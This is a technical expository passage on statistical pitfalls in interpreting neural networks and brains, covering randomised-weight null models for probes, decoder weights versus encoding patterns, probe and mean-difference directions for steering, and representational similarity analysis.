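
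### Reforms in brain imaging

Correction for multiple tests became much more common. By 2012, when the salmon study won an Ig Nobel Prize, the share of papers without such correction had reportedly fallen to about 10%. The corrections also needed checking. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson reported in 2016 that widely used methods for testing clusters of voxels produced too many false positives.

Analysts can avoid circular analysis by using independent information to select voxels. Vul and colleagues suggested selecting them by anatomy or a different contrast, or using half of the scanner runs to select voxels and the other half to measure the effect. In a decoding study, the analyst can select voxels separately for each training set, without using the test trials.

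Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that circular reasoning affected more than 3,000 studies of brain networks over the previous decade. He uses the term more broadly, to include studies that present a consequence of known facts as a new discovery. As a remedy, he proposes building the known facts into a benchmark model and testing whether that model already accounts for the new finding. Random noise is too weak a comparison for this purpose, in artificial networks as well as in brains.

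### What an untrained network passes on

Researchers can usually test a probe on thousands of examples, so small samples are less of a problem for artificial networks. Searching over layers can still mislead. If a researcher tests a probe on 40 examples at each of a model's 32 layers, the probability that at least one layer passes the 5% level by chance is 73%, assuming the layers are independent. Choosing the layer on one set of examples and reporting its accuracy on another solves this problem.

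Even with a large test set, 50% is the wrong comparison, because a probe can beat it on an untrained language model. Such a model represents each word by a list of random numbers. If "great" has the vector (0.3, −1.2) and "awful" has (0.8, 0.5), a weighted sum with weights (0.5, 1.7) gives −1.89 for "great" and 1.25 for "awful", so a linear probe can separate reviews that contain one word from reviews that contain the other. The probe learns from the labels which word goes with a bad review, and the network contributes only a different vector for each word.

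Layers with random weights mix these vectors, but different texts usually still produce different activity. Random layers can even make a property easier to decode, because random connections can produce mixed selectivity, as in the reservoir simulation.

The dead salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs, so its active voxels were statistical accidents, and a correction removed them. An untrained network's activity does contain information about the text, so a correction should not remove it, but it would be wrong to credit that information to training.

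*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper first published in December 2025 and later revised, collects results of this kind. Feature attribution methods, which highlight the parts of an input that influenced an output, can produce plausible pictures even after the network's weights are randomised. Sparse autoencoders also find apparently interpretable features in random networks.

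The paper's own demonstration uses the language model BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. For each layer, the researchers averaged the activation vectors over each sentence and correlated the main directions of variation with whether the review was positive. They deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, and several correlations passed the 5% level. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment with what they call "nontrivial" cross-validated accuracy. With 300 balanced examples, an accuracy of 55% is enough to pass the binomial test.

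The paper describes the correlations as the easy case, because correcting for multiple tests should remove them. The harder cases are probes that do much better than chance but no better than probes on a randomised network.

### Testing against randomised weights

To detect the harder cases, the paper's appendix proposes a test that treats the randomised network as the null model. The researcher trains a probe on the real network, then trains the same kind of probe on B copies with random weights. If b of the copies do at least as well as the real network, the p value is:

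p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised copies of the network, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%, so the real network must score higher than every copy for its result to be significant at the 5% level. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks instead keep the network and randomise the labels.

The researchers tried the test on three probing tasks, with 20 randomised copies for each.

| Task | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomised copies |
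|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (1,000 sentences) | BERT | Every layer much better | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech (500 sentences) | BERT | Clearly better, with a peak in the middle layers | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Coordinates of named places | Pythia-160M | Better from the word vectors onwards | Final layers significantly better |

For the place names, the randomised copies of the model had random layers but kept the trained word vectors. The word vectors alone predicted the coordinates about 100 standard deviations better than guessing. In the final layers, the fully trained model was about 25 standard deviations better than the randomised copies. The trained layers therefore add something, but much of the apparent "world map" comes from the word vectors.

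The sentiment result does not show that BERT lacks a representation of sentiment. Individual words often reveal whether a review is positive, so a probe can do well even if the network contributes little. Training could make more difference on a harder task, such as recognising that "not bad" is praise. The effect also grew in the later layers, where it might be significant in a larger experiment.

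Twenty copies are also too few for a Bonferroni correction over many layers. BERT has 12 layers, so the correction requires p values below 0.42%, which takes at least 239 copies. Comparing the real network's best layer with the best layer of each copy also accounts for the search over layers, and can give a significant result with only 20 copies.

Even a well-powered test of whether a feature is easier to decode from a trained network than from a random one does not establish whether the feature affects the output. Training can discard information that a task does not need, so a feature that affects the output may be no easier to decode than in a random network. Training can also make a feature easier to decode without the feature affecting the output.

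### Other null models

Randomising all the weights answers only one question. The paper proposes several alternatives, most of which need little extra computation. The table lists them alongside questions they can help answer.

| Null model | Question |
|---|---|
| All weights randomised | Does the result depend on training at all? |
| Layers randomised, word vectors kept | Was the information already in the word vectors? |
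| One block of layers randomised | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Activation vectors rotated at random | Does the result depend on the individual units? |
| Labels shuffled or inputs permuted | Would the method find something if the activity and the labels were unrelated? |
| Partly trained version of the network | Does the result depend on the later stages of training? |

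The wrong null model can make a test useless. Randomly rotating a layer's activations preserves all distances and angles, so a linear probe should do equally well before and after. Rotation is therefore uninformative as a null model for such a probe. It is useful for testing claims about single units, because it keeps the layer's information but distributes it differently across units.

Neuroscientists can simulate a system that lacks the structure being tested for, although they can't randomise a brain's connections and scan it again. Roth and colleagues did this with a model of V1 in which no voxel preferred any orientation, and the model still produced a radial map. Cowell and Cottrell did the same with a network that had no face module. These were stronger tests than scanning a dead salmon, because both models responded to the pictures.

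### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four problems that researchers often group as "fragility". Most of the examples below come from cases discussed earlier.

| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Limited data, random seeds or uncorrected tests distort the result | A probe gets 24 of 40 test examples right by luck |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | In the button task, a linear readout of colour and shape gets at most three of the four stimuli right |
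| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two probes are 98% accurate on simple statements, one relying mainly on truth and the other on familiarity |
| Mismatch between quantity and claim | The researcher measures one thing and draws a conclusion about another | Accurate decoding of sentiment is taken as evidence that the network computes sentiment |

More data and proper corrections reduce estimation error, but misspecification calls for a wider class of explanations, such as nonlinear readouts. A null model can expose many mismatches, as the randomised BERT did.

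The paper presents non-identifiability as the most fundamental problem because more data of the same kind does not solve it. A million more simple statements about cities would not separate the truth probe from the familiarity probe, but a few negated statements would. Restricting the permitted explanations can also help. Interventions face a related problem when a network has redundant pathways that can each produce the output alone.

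### Objections and exploratory work

Some researchers expect better methods to solve these problems without a general statistical framework. The paper replies that many improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's expressivity, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This is a fair description of probing, but a better method can also provide a new kind of evidence, which no significance test can do.

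Another objection is that a trained network implements one particular algorithm, so there is a right answer. The paper does not deny this, but points out that the evidence must still be able to single out that algorithm. Preferring the simplest explanation does not always leave only one candidate. In small networks, Méloux and colleagues (2025) found many incompatible circuits (sets of components that reproduce a behaviour) even after selecting for accuracy and small size.

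A more practical approach is to judge explanations by whether they are useful. The paper largely agrees but notes that a test of usefulness also needs a baseline. When Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested interpretability tools, their baseline was an agent that saw only the conversation. Without it, the tools could have received credit for predictions that the agent could make from the conversation alone.

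The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. Requiring a null model for every observation would slow this work and might discourage researchers from following up unexpected patterns. Bennett and colleagues made a similar exception for fMRI, accepting a lenient threshold for choosing a region if the researcher then tested that region on independent data.

The exemption therefore depends on what the researcher does next. In the case of the Russian answer, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the autoencoder's descriptions as a lead and found faulty training examples, which were evidence whether or not the descriptions were accurate.

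## Decoder weights and the direction in which a feature is encoded

When a decoder is trained to predict a condition from brain activity, a voxel can get a large weight only because it helps to cancel noise in other voxels. Researchers often plot the weights on a map of the brain and wrongly assume that the voxels with the largest weights carry the information. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains the problem and derives a correction for linear decoders. For the same reason, the weights of a probe on an artificial network usually differ from the direction in which the network encodes a feature.

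### A channel without signal

Haufe and colleagues use "channel" for anything a researcher measures, such as a voxel or an electrode. In their simplest example, channel 1 records the signal of interest, s, plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat. Channel 2 records only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

Suppose that s is −1 in condition A and 1 in condition B, so its variance is 1, and that d is independent normal noise with a variance of 4. A decoder that uses only channel 1 identifies the condition on 69% of trials, and one that uses only channel 2 does no better than guessing. But a decoder with weights (1, −1) is always right, because x₁ − x₂ cancels the noise and leaves s. Its weight on channel 2 is equal in magnitude to its weight on channel 1, although channel 2 contains no signal.

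To find out where the signal is, the analyst multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the channels. Channel 1 has a variance of 5, channel 2 has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4:

- Channel 1: 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1
- Channel 2: 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0

The result, (1, 0), is the *pattern*. It gives the change in each channel when s rises by 1, and it correctly shows that only channel 1 contains the signal.

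Weights can also hide a signal or reverse its sign, as two variations on the example show.

| Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Best weights | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| s + d | d | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| s | s + d | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 2s + d | s + d | (1, −1) | (2, 1) |

In the second row, channel 2 contains the signal at full strength but gets no weight, because channel 1 has a cleaner copy. In the third row, channel 2 rises with the signal but has a negative weight.

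Another possible explanation for the ventricle voxels in the film-rating competition that Hebart and Baker describe is that the winning classifier used them to subtract noise from voxels elsewhere.

### The general formula

A linear decoder with one or more outputs computes ŝ = Wᵀx, where each column of W contains the weights for one output. The patterns are the columns of:

A = Σₓ W Σ_ŝ⁻¹

Here Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the channels and Σ_ŝ is the covariance matrix of the outputs. With a single output, each channel's entry is its covariance with the output, divided by the output's variance.

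The formula assumes that the data follow a linear model, x = Aŝ + ε, in which the remainder ε is uncorrelated with the outputs. It also assumes that all variables have a mean of zero and that no output is a weighted sum of the others. Haufe and colleagues prove that A is unique under these conditions. Nonlinear decoders rarely have such a formula, but the analyst can still fit a model that predicts each channel from the decoder's output.

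The pattern describes whatever the decoder extracted, which may not be the signal of interest. If the decoder in the first example used only channel 1, its output would be s + d and the formula would give the pattern (1, 0.8), which wrongly suggests that channel 2 contains a strong signal. Haufe and colleagues therefore suggest using accuracy on held-out data to judge whether a pattern is worth interpreting.

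Correlated processes make the pattern ambiguous. If the heartbeat changed with the task, so that s and d had a correlation of 0.5, the pattern would be (2, 1). Channel 2 would then predict the condition, but one couldn't tell from the pattern that it did so through the heartbeat.

Weights are proportional to the pattern if the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variances, which is rarely true of brain recordings. For decoders fitted by ordinary least squares, including the Fisher linear discriminant, the pattern for a single label is proportional to each channel's covariance with that label, which an analyst could calculate one channel at a time without a decoder. So although combining channels improves prediction, with these decoders it adds nothing to a univariate analysis for locating the signal.

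Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, in which a strong disturbance partly overlapped with the signal. The resulting patterns correlated with the true distribution of the signal at 0.96 to 0.99, compared with 0.44 for the weights of an ordinary logistic regression. The decoders consistently gave large weights to an area that contained the disturbance but no signal, so a significance test on the weights would have supported the false conclusion that the area contained signal.

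A similar difference appeared in real electrical recordings from the scalp of a resting person. A single source in the brain could explain each of five patterns almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but the correlations for the corresponding weights were only 0.27 to 0.56.

*A critique of multi-voxel pattern analysis* gives a further reason not to interpret a classifier's weights: the fitted classifier varies from run to run.

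### How the penalty shapes the map

An fMRI decoder usually has far more weights than there are trials, so many sets of weights fit the training data. Analysts choose among them by adding a penalty to the prediction error. The *L1* penalty, or LASSO, is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and it sets many weights to exactly zero. The *L2* penalty, or ridge, is based on the sum of the squared weights, and it spreads the weight over many voxels.

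Suppose two voxels contain the same noiseless signal s, slightly stronger in the first, so that x₁ = 1.1s and x₂ = s. Both sets of weights below recover s.

| Weights | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| (0.91, 0) | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| (0.50, 0.45) | 0.95 | 0.45 |

The L1 penalty favours the first set and the L2 penalty the second. An analyst who took the weights to show where the feature is encoded would conclude that the code was local from the first set and distributed from the second, although the data are the same. The formula gives the same pattern, (1.1, 1), for both sets of weights.

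Penalties can still help because they often make a decoder more accurate when data are scarce, and a more accurate decoder gives a better pattern. In Haufe and colleagues' simulation, penalties raised the weights' correlation with the true distribution to 0.65 for L1 and 0.76 for L2, but the patterns' correlation was still much higher. An analyst with reason to expect a local code can apply the L1 penalty to the pattern instead of the weights.

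### A penalty that allows local and distributed codes

Cox and Rogers (2021), in *Finding Distributed Needles in Neural Haystacks*, tried to avoid deciding in advance whether a code is local. They first compared the usual penalties on simulated data from ten copies of a small neural network, where they knew which units carried information about two categories. The L1 and L2 decoders had similar accuracies (57% and 59%), but the L1 decoder reliably selected only three units and missed most of the informative ones. The L2 decoder gave some weight to every unit, and even its largest weights were no more likely than chance to fall on informative units.

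Their alternative groups voxels from all participants into overlapping sets, according to their position in a common brain space. For each set, it adds the following penalty:

(1 − γ) · Σ|w| + γ · √(Σw²)

The first term favours using few voxels. The second favours voxels that lie close together, because two weights of 1 add about 1.41 to the penalty if they are in the same set but 2 if they are in separate sets. Cross-validation determines γ and the overall strength of the penalty. Weights can differ between people, even in sign. In the simulation, this decoder reached 68% and found most of the informative units, including those scattered between distant regions.

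Cox and Rogers then applied the new method to scans of ten people looking at pictures of celebrities, famous places and objects. The L1 decoder distinguished faces from the other pictures with 89% accuracy, using mainly areas at the back of the brain that researchers already associated with faces. The new decoder was about as accurate, at 87%, but selected voxels in all four lobes. For places, it selected a much more localised set of voxels, so the method does not always produce a widespread map.

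The two decoders for faces were about equally accurate, so their accuracy could not show which map was right. The additional voxels might only have been cancelling noise, like channel 2. Cox and Rogers tested this by training new decoders on separate parts of the brain. Accuracy was 83% using only the established face and place areas, 87% using only the rest of the cortex, and 86% using only the frontal and parietal lobes. A region without any signal could not have reached these accuracies alone, so the results are good evidence that the information is widespread. An L1 decoder also reached 82% in the frontal and parietal lobes, where the whole-brain L1 map had shown nothing.

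It is less certain that this information concerns face perception. The faces belonged to celebrities, and participants rated how much they liked them, so the frontal and parietal activity could reflect what participants knew or felt about the celebrities. Cox and Rogers also take negative weights to mean that faces reduced activity in a region. This does not follow, because a voxel with a negative weight can respond more to faces, as channel 2 does in the third row of the first table. They could have checked whether activity fell by calculating the pattern.

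The best decoders mostly used between 200 and 400 voxels per person, so cross-validation roughly determined how many voxels to use. It did little to determine how strongly to group them, because many values of the penalty parameter γ gave almost the same accuracy.

### Probe weights and mean differences in networks

One simple way to find a direction for a feature in a layer of an artificial network is to train a linear probe and take its weight vector. Another is to compute the *mean difference*, which is the average activation vector of inputs with the feature minus that of inputs without it. The probe's weights show how to detect the feature, while the mean difference shows how the activity changes when the feature is present. If the probe is a Fisher discriminant, Haufe and colleagues' formula turns its weights into a multiple of the mean difference.

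The decoder weights for a feature differ from the direction in which it is encoded when other features overlap with it, as they do in superposition. In the earlier example, "cat" had the direction (1, 0) and "happy" had the direction (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a third feature, "rainy", has the direction (0, 1), and each feature is present in half of the texts, independently of the others. The best weights for detecting "cat" depend on which other features vary in the training texts.

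| Other features that vary | Probe weights for "cat" | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | (1, −0.75) | (1, 0) |
| Rainy | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Happy and rainy | (1, −0.29) | (1, 0) |

A good detector for "cat" subtracts interference from the other features. Its weights therefore change with the training texts, even though the network always encodes "cat" in the same direction. In the last row, three features share two dimensions, so the best weights are a compromise.

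The distinction matters for *steering*, in which a researcher adds a direction to the activation vector while the model runs to change its output. Adding (1, 0) raises "cat" by 1 and leaves "happy" unchanged. Adding the probe weights (1, −0.75) raises "cat" by 1.56 but also lowers "happy" by 0.94.

The mean difference has its own weakness, because it includes any feature correlated with the label. If "happy" is present in 65% of the texts about cats and 35% of the others, the mean difference becomes (1.18, 0.24). Steering with it would make the text happier as well as more about cats.

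### Truth directions in Llama 2

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) pointed out that logistic regression can miss a feature's direction because it adjusts for overlapping features. They proposed using the difference between class means instead and compared the two methods on true and false statements.

They found each direction using statements about which country a city is in, then added it to the activity of Llama 2 while the model classified false statements about the meaning of Spanish words. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements as true with as much confidence as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the mean difference scored 0.77 and the logistic probe 0.13, although the two methods classified the Spanish statements with very similar accuracy. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the scores were almost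 equal, at 0.58 and 0.55.

The comparison slightly favours the mean difference. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same probe output as the average true statement. The logistic probe's vector is then shorter than the mean difference unless the two point the same way. In the "cat" example, it would be (0.64, −0.48), with a length of 0.8 instead of 1. Some of the gap in the smaller model may therefore arise because the probe's vector changes the activations less.

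Successful steering also does not establish what a direction represents. Marks and Tegmark calculated another mean difference from texts that were not factual statements and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. As a probe, this direction classified truth poorly overall and did worse than chance on some datasets. Yet when used for steering, it scored 0.70 in the 13-billion-parameter model, probably because the truth of statements about Spanish words is strongly correlated (0.95) with the probability of the text.

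### Detection and steering compared

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared many methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma 2 models. They measured detection by the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. For steering, a language model rated the output for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, giving a combined score from 0 to 2. They chose the best steering strength separately for each method and concept, which avoids the problem of unequal vector lengths.

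| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The mean difference and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference steered the model more than twice as well. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected a concept greatly improved detection but not steering. However, a single direction trained for both tasks did well at both, so the two aims need not conflict much. Many directions detect a concept almost equally well, and ordinary probe training does not select the one that steers best. All these methods steered the model less well than asking it to include the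 concept.

A sparse autoencoder already has separate vectors for the two tasks. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) use the distinction between weights and patterns to justify treating the decoder's vectors, not the encoder's, as the feature directions. They labelled the features using the tags on Stack Exchange posts and steered models much better than Wu and colleagues had, though still not as well as prompting does. Part of the improvement may come from testing only the features that best matched a tag, whereas Wu and colleagues started from a fixed list of concepts.

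Wu and colleagues compared only a few fixed directions. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, instead tested a continuous range between the two kinds:

w ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the mean difference, Σ_W is the covariance of the activity within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that adjusts strongly for other variation, as a good detector does, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. To compare the directions fairly, they set the steering strength so that each one changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

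Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models from different developers. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection was. The mean difference was not always best for steering. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when they used the same kind of text for detection and steering. The evidence that the best direction for detection is usually not the best for steering is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular alternative for steering.

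Researchers also need to transfer the two kinds of direction between models differently. If h_B ≈ M h_A predicts model B's activation vectors from model A's, a shift δ in model A becomes Mδ in model B. A probe with weights w needs a map in the other direction, h_A ≈ N h_B, to convert model B's activity into model A's space before scoring it. Its weights in model B are therefore Nᵀw. Sadeghi and Becker found that transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance. Transferred mean differences kept a smaller share of their steering effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

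Steering with an accurate mean difference may still have no effect on the output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that steering depends on how well a concept aligns with the model's output layer. A measure of this alignment predicted the strongest steering effect across 24 concept families, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering towards a continent raised the probability of the intended answer by as much as 77 percentage points, while steering towards concepts related to odd and even numbers typically changed it by less than one point. A failed attempt to steer is therefore weak evidence that a layer does not encode the concept.

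## Representational geometry

A feature's direction is a list of weights for particular voxels or units, so it has no direct meaning in another brain or network. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) avoids this problem by measuring the distances between each system's responses to the same set of stimuli, then comparing those distances across systems. The distances within a system make up its *representational geometry*.

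### From responses to a table of distances

Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 1 if a picture contains a face and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the picture shows an outdoor scene and 0 otherwise. Four pictures cover all the combinations. The table gives the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between each pair of activation vectors.

| | Indoors | Indoors, face | Outdoors | Outdoors, face |
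|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Indoors, face | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Outdoors | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1 |
| Outdoors, face | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the full procedure. The analyst estimates an activation vector for each stimulus and computes the distance between every pair of vectors. For n stimuli, this gives a table of n(n − 1)/2 different distances. A common alternative to Euclidean distance is *correlation distance*, which is 1 minus the correlation between two vectors across voxels.

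The analyst then makes a second table for the same stimuli, which can come from another brain region, another species, a layer of a network or people's judgements of similarity. Next, the analyst correlates the corresponding distances in the two tables. Nili and colleagues recommend a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances, because a method such as fMRI may distort their sizes. The analyst tests the correlation with a permutation test that shuffles the stimulus labels of one table. An ordinary significance test would be wrong because distances that share a stimulus are not independent.

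Even a correct model would not reach a correlation of 1, because each person's table contains noise. The *noise ceiling* is an estimate of how high a correct model could score. The analyst calculates its upper limit by correlating each person's table with the average table of the whole group, which gives too high a value because the average includes that person's own noise. The lower limit is calculated by correlating each table with the average of everyone else's. If the limits are 0.50 and 0.60 and a model scores 0.35, there is room for a better model. If it scores 0.55, only more precise measurements could reveal any remaining faults.

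### Monkeys and humans

*Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, 2008) used RSA to compare how a high-level visual area in humans and monkeys responded to the same 92 pictures of isolated objects. The monkey data were the firing rates of 674 neurons in two animals, recorded one cell at a time with electrodes. The human data were unsmoothed fMRI patterns from four people, with 316 voxels, each about 2 millimetres wide, selected using separate runs. Each species' table contained 4,186 correlation distances, one for each pair of pictures.

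The two tables correlated at 0.49. In both species, the pictures formed two main clusters, animate and inanimate, and faces and bodies formed smaller clusters among the animate ones. The distances also correlated within many of these broad categories, so the categories alone do not fully explain the match.

| Pairs of pictures | Correlation between species |
|---|---|
| All | 0.49 |
| Both animate | 0.51 |
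| Both inanimate | 0.20 |
| One animate, one inanimate | 0.19 |
| Both of humans | 0.66 |
| Both faces, human or animal | 0.31 |
| Both human faces | −0.05 (not significant) |

The categories were much less distinct in early visual cortex. In human inferior temporal cortex, pairs that crossed the boundary between animate and inanimate were on average 36 percentile points further apart than pairs on the same side. In early visual cortex, the difference was 2 to 7 points, depending on how many voxels the analysis included.

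Decoding could not have provided this comparison. A linear decoder for the monkey data has 674 weights, one for each neuron, which cannot be applied to 316 human voxels. Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that neurons cannot be matched one to one even within a species, because individuals have different numbers of them. Separate decoders could have shown that both species distinguish faces from houses, but not whether both place monkey faces closer to human faces than to hands. RSA also did not require the researchers to choose the categories in advance.

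A correlation of 0.49 leaves about three quarters of the variance in the distances unexplained. Some of this is measurement noise, and some may be a real difference between the species. Kriegeskorte and colleagues concluded that primates may share a common code, but quite different codes can produce similar distances.

### Rotated codes

Applying the earlier 45-degree rotation to the activation vectors of the four pictures gives the following responses.

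| Picture | Original units | Rotated units |
|---|---|---|
| Indoors | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Indoors, face | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Outdoors | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Outdoors, face | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

The four points still form a square with sides of 1, so every Euclidean distance is unchanged, although both units now respond to both features. The two codes would match perfectly under RSA.

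In *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) give a similar example with two groups of neurons. They treat ignoring the difference between the two codes as a deliberate simplification, because a linear decoder can read both equally well. This is reasonable if we want to know what information later stages could extract. However, similar geometry in two systems does not show that their individual neurons or units respond to the same things.

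### Three features in a plane

Distances can also hide superposition, as in the earlier arrangement of three unit-length feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The table compares the distances between stimuli in this code with those in an orthogonal code, which gives each feature its own dimension. A blank stimulus has none of the features.

| Stimuli compared | Orthogonal code | Three directions in a plane |
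|---|---|---|
| Two different single features | 1.41 | 1.73 |
| Blank and one feature | 1 | 1 |
| Blank and two features together | 1.41 | 1 |
| Blank and all three together | 1.73 | 0 |

If the features are presented only one at a time, all the distances within each code are equal, so the codes differ only in overall scale, which does not affect RSA. This is possible because the three points from the orthogonal code lie in a plane, as any three points do.

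With a blank stimulus added, the two codes differ in the ratios between distances but not in the order of those distances, so a rank correlation still would not separate them. It would if the stimuli also included combinations of features. In the orthogonal code, two features together are further from the blank than one feature is. In the plane, both are equally far from the blank, and all three features together cancel out and coincide with it.

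When there are many features, presenting them one at a time does not hide superposition completely. A set of d points at equal distances from each other needs at least d − 1 dimensions, so a layer with far fewer dimensions must place some features closer together than others. If the overlaps are small, though, noise could easily hide these differences in distance. An experiment designed to detect superposition should therefore include combinations of features, which requires some idea of what the features are.

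### Mean subtraction and noise

The distances also depend on preprocessing. Many analysts subtract each voxel's mean over all stimuli, as Haxby and colleagues did in 2001. This leaves Euclidean distances unchanged, because it subtracts the same vector from every pattern, but it can change correlation distances substantially.

Suppose three voxels respond with (7, 2, 0) to stimulus A and (5, 4, 0) to stimulus B. The correlation distance between the two patterns is 0.16, so they look similar. If A and B are the only stimuli, subtracting the mean pattern leaves (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), and the distance becomes 2, the highest possible value. If the experiment also includes a stimulus C with the response (0, 3, 6), the distance between A and B after subtraction is only 0.35. Subtracting the mean pattern can therefore make the measured similarity of two stimuli depend on which other stimuli the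 researcher chose.

Noise normalisation can reverse the order of distances between stimuli. Suppose two stimuli differ by 2 in a voxel whose noise has a standard deviation of 4, and another two differ by 1 in a voxel whose noise has a standard deviation of 1. The first pair is further apart in the raw data. After dividing each voxel by the standard deviation of its noise, the distances are 0.5 and 1, so the second pair is further apart.

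Both orders are valid, because raw distances measure the size of the response differences, while normalised distances measure how reliably a decoder could tell the stimuli apart. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen show that Euclidean distances determine a linear decoder's performance only if the noise is equal and independent across channels. They recommend transforming the data to approximate this condition, which also involves removing correlations between the noise in different voxels.

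Noise also makes distances too large, because two recordings of the same stimulus never match exactly. Nili and colleagues propose a cross-validated measure that avoids this bias. They fit a linear discriminant between two stimuli to one part of the data and measure how well it separates the same two stimuli in the other part. If the true distance is zero, the estimates are negative as often as positive.

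### Stimuli that make different codes look alike

Suppose one system encodes only an object's size and another encodes only its brightness. If four objects have sizes 1, 2, 5 and 6, and each object's brightness equals its size, the two systems produce identical tables of distances between the objects, although they have no feature in common. If the brightness values are instead 5, 1, 6 and 2, the correlation between the tables is −0.57.

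In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call the false match a "mimic effect" and the dependence on the stimuli a "modulation effect". To test whether both can occur in realistic systems, they trained one image classifier on ordinary photographs and another on the same photographs, each with one added coloured pixel whose position indicated the category. The second network relied entirely on the pixel, and its accuracy fell almost to chance without it.

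The pixels were placed so that categories far apart in the first network also had pixels far apart. On pictures with the pixels, the two networks were almost as similar by RSA as two normally trained networks. The similarity was much lower with other pixel positions or on pictures without the pixels. In another experiment, a network that relied on a small patch matched recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex as closely as a normally trained network did.

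Choosing pixel positions to fit a known table of distances is artificial. The paper's last experiment is harder to dismiss because the positions came only from the category structure of the popular image set from the 2008 study. The pixels for animate categories were close together, those for faces were closer still, and so on. A network trained to use these pixels matched human inferior temporal cortex as well as a normally trained one did. The match was significantly weaker when the pixels were in random positions.

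A shared hierarchy of categories can therefore produce a high score without shared features, but it does not fully explain the 2008 result. The distances still correlated significantly between monkeys and humans within three of the hierarchy's six lowest-level categories (human bodies, natural objects and artificial objects). Similar responses to visual shape might account for these correlations. In humans, the distances in early visual cortex correlated at 0.38 with those in inferior temporal cortex, including within categories.

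Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they have not found an actual confound behind the published matches between networks and brains. They also stress that their results are "not an indictment of RSA per se", and recommend comparing brain data with tables that follow from a specific hypothesis. Another reason for caution, according to the abstract of a later paper, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, is that networks with high RSA scores fail to account for the results of most vision experiments in psychology.

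### Features with little variance

A feature can be essential to what a system does and still have little effect on the distances between its activity patterns. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two features of its input, an easy one that a weighted sum can compute and a hard one that is highly nonlinear. The network learned both perfectly. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in activity and the hard one only about 5%.

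A simple calculation shows how this affects RSA. Suppose the two features are binary, their directions are at right angles, and the easy one has ten times the variance. Two stimuli then have a squared distance of 1 if they differ only in the hard feature, 10 if they differ only in the easy one, and 11 if they differ in both, because squared distances add. The correlation between these distances and the squared distances of a system that computes only the easy feature is above 0.99. For a system that computes only the hard feature, it is −0.42. If both features had the same variance, both correlations would be 0.5.

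Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. Networks that computed both features looked very similar to those that computed only the easy one, and very different from those that computed only the hard one. In some cases, networks trained on the same hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easier tasks.

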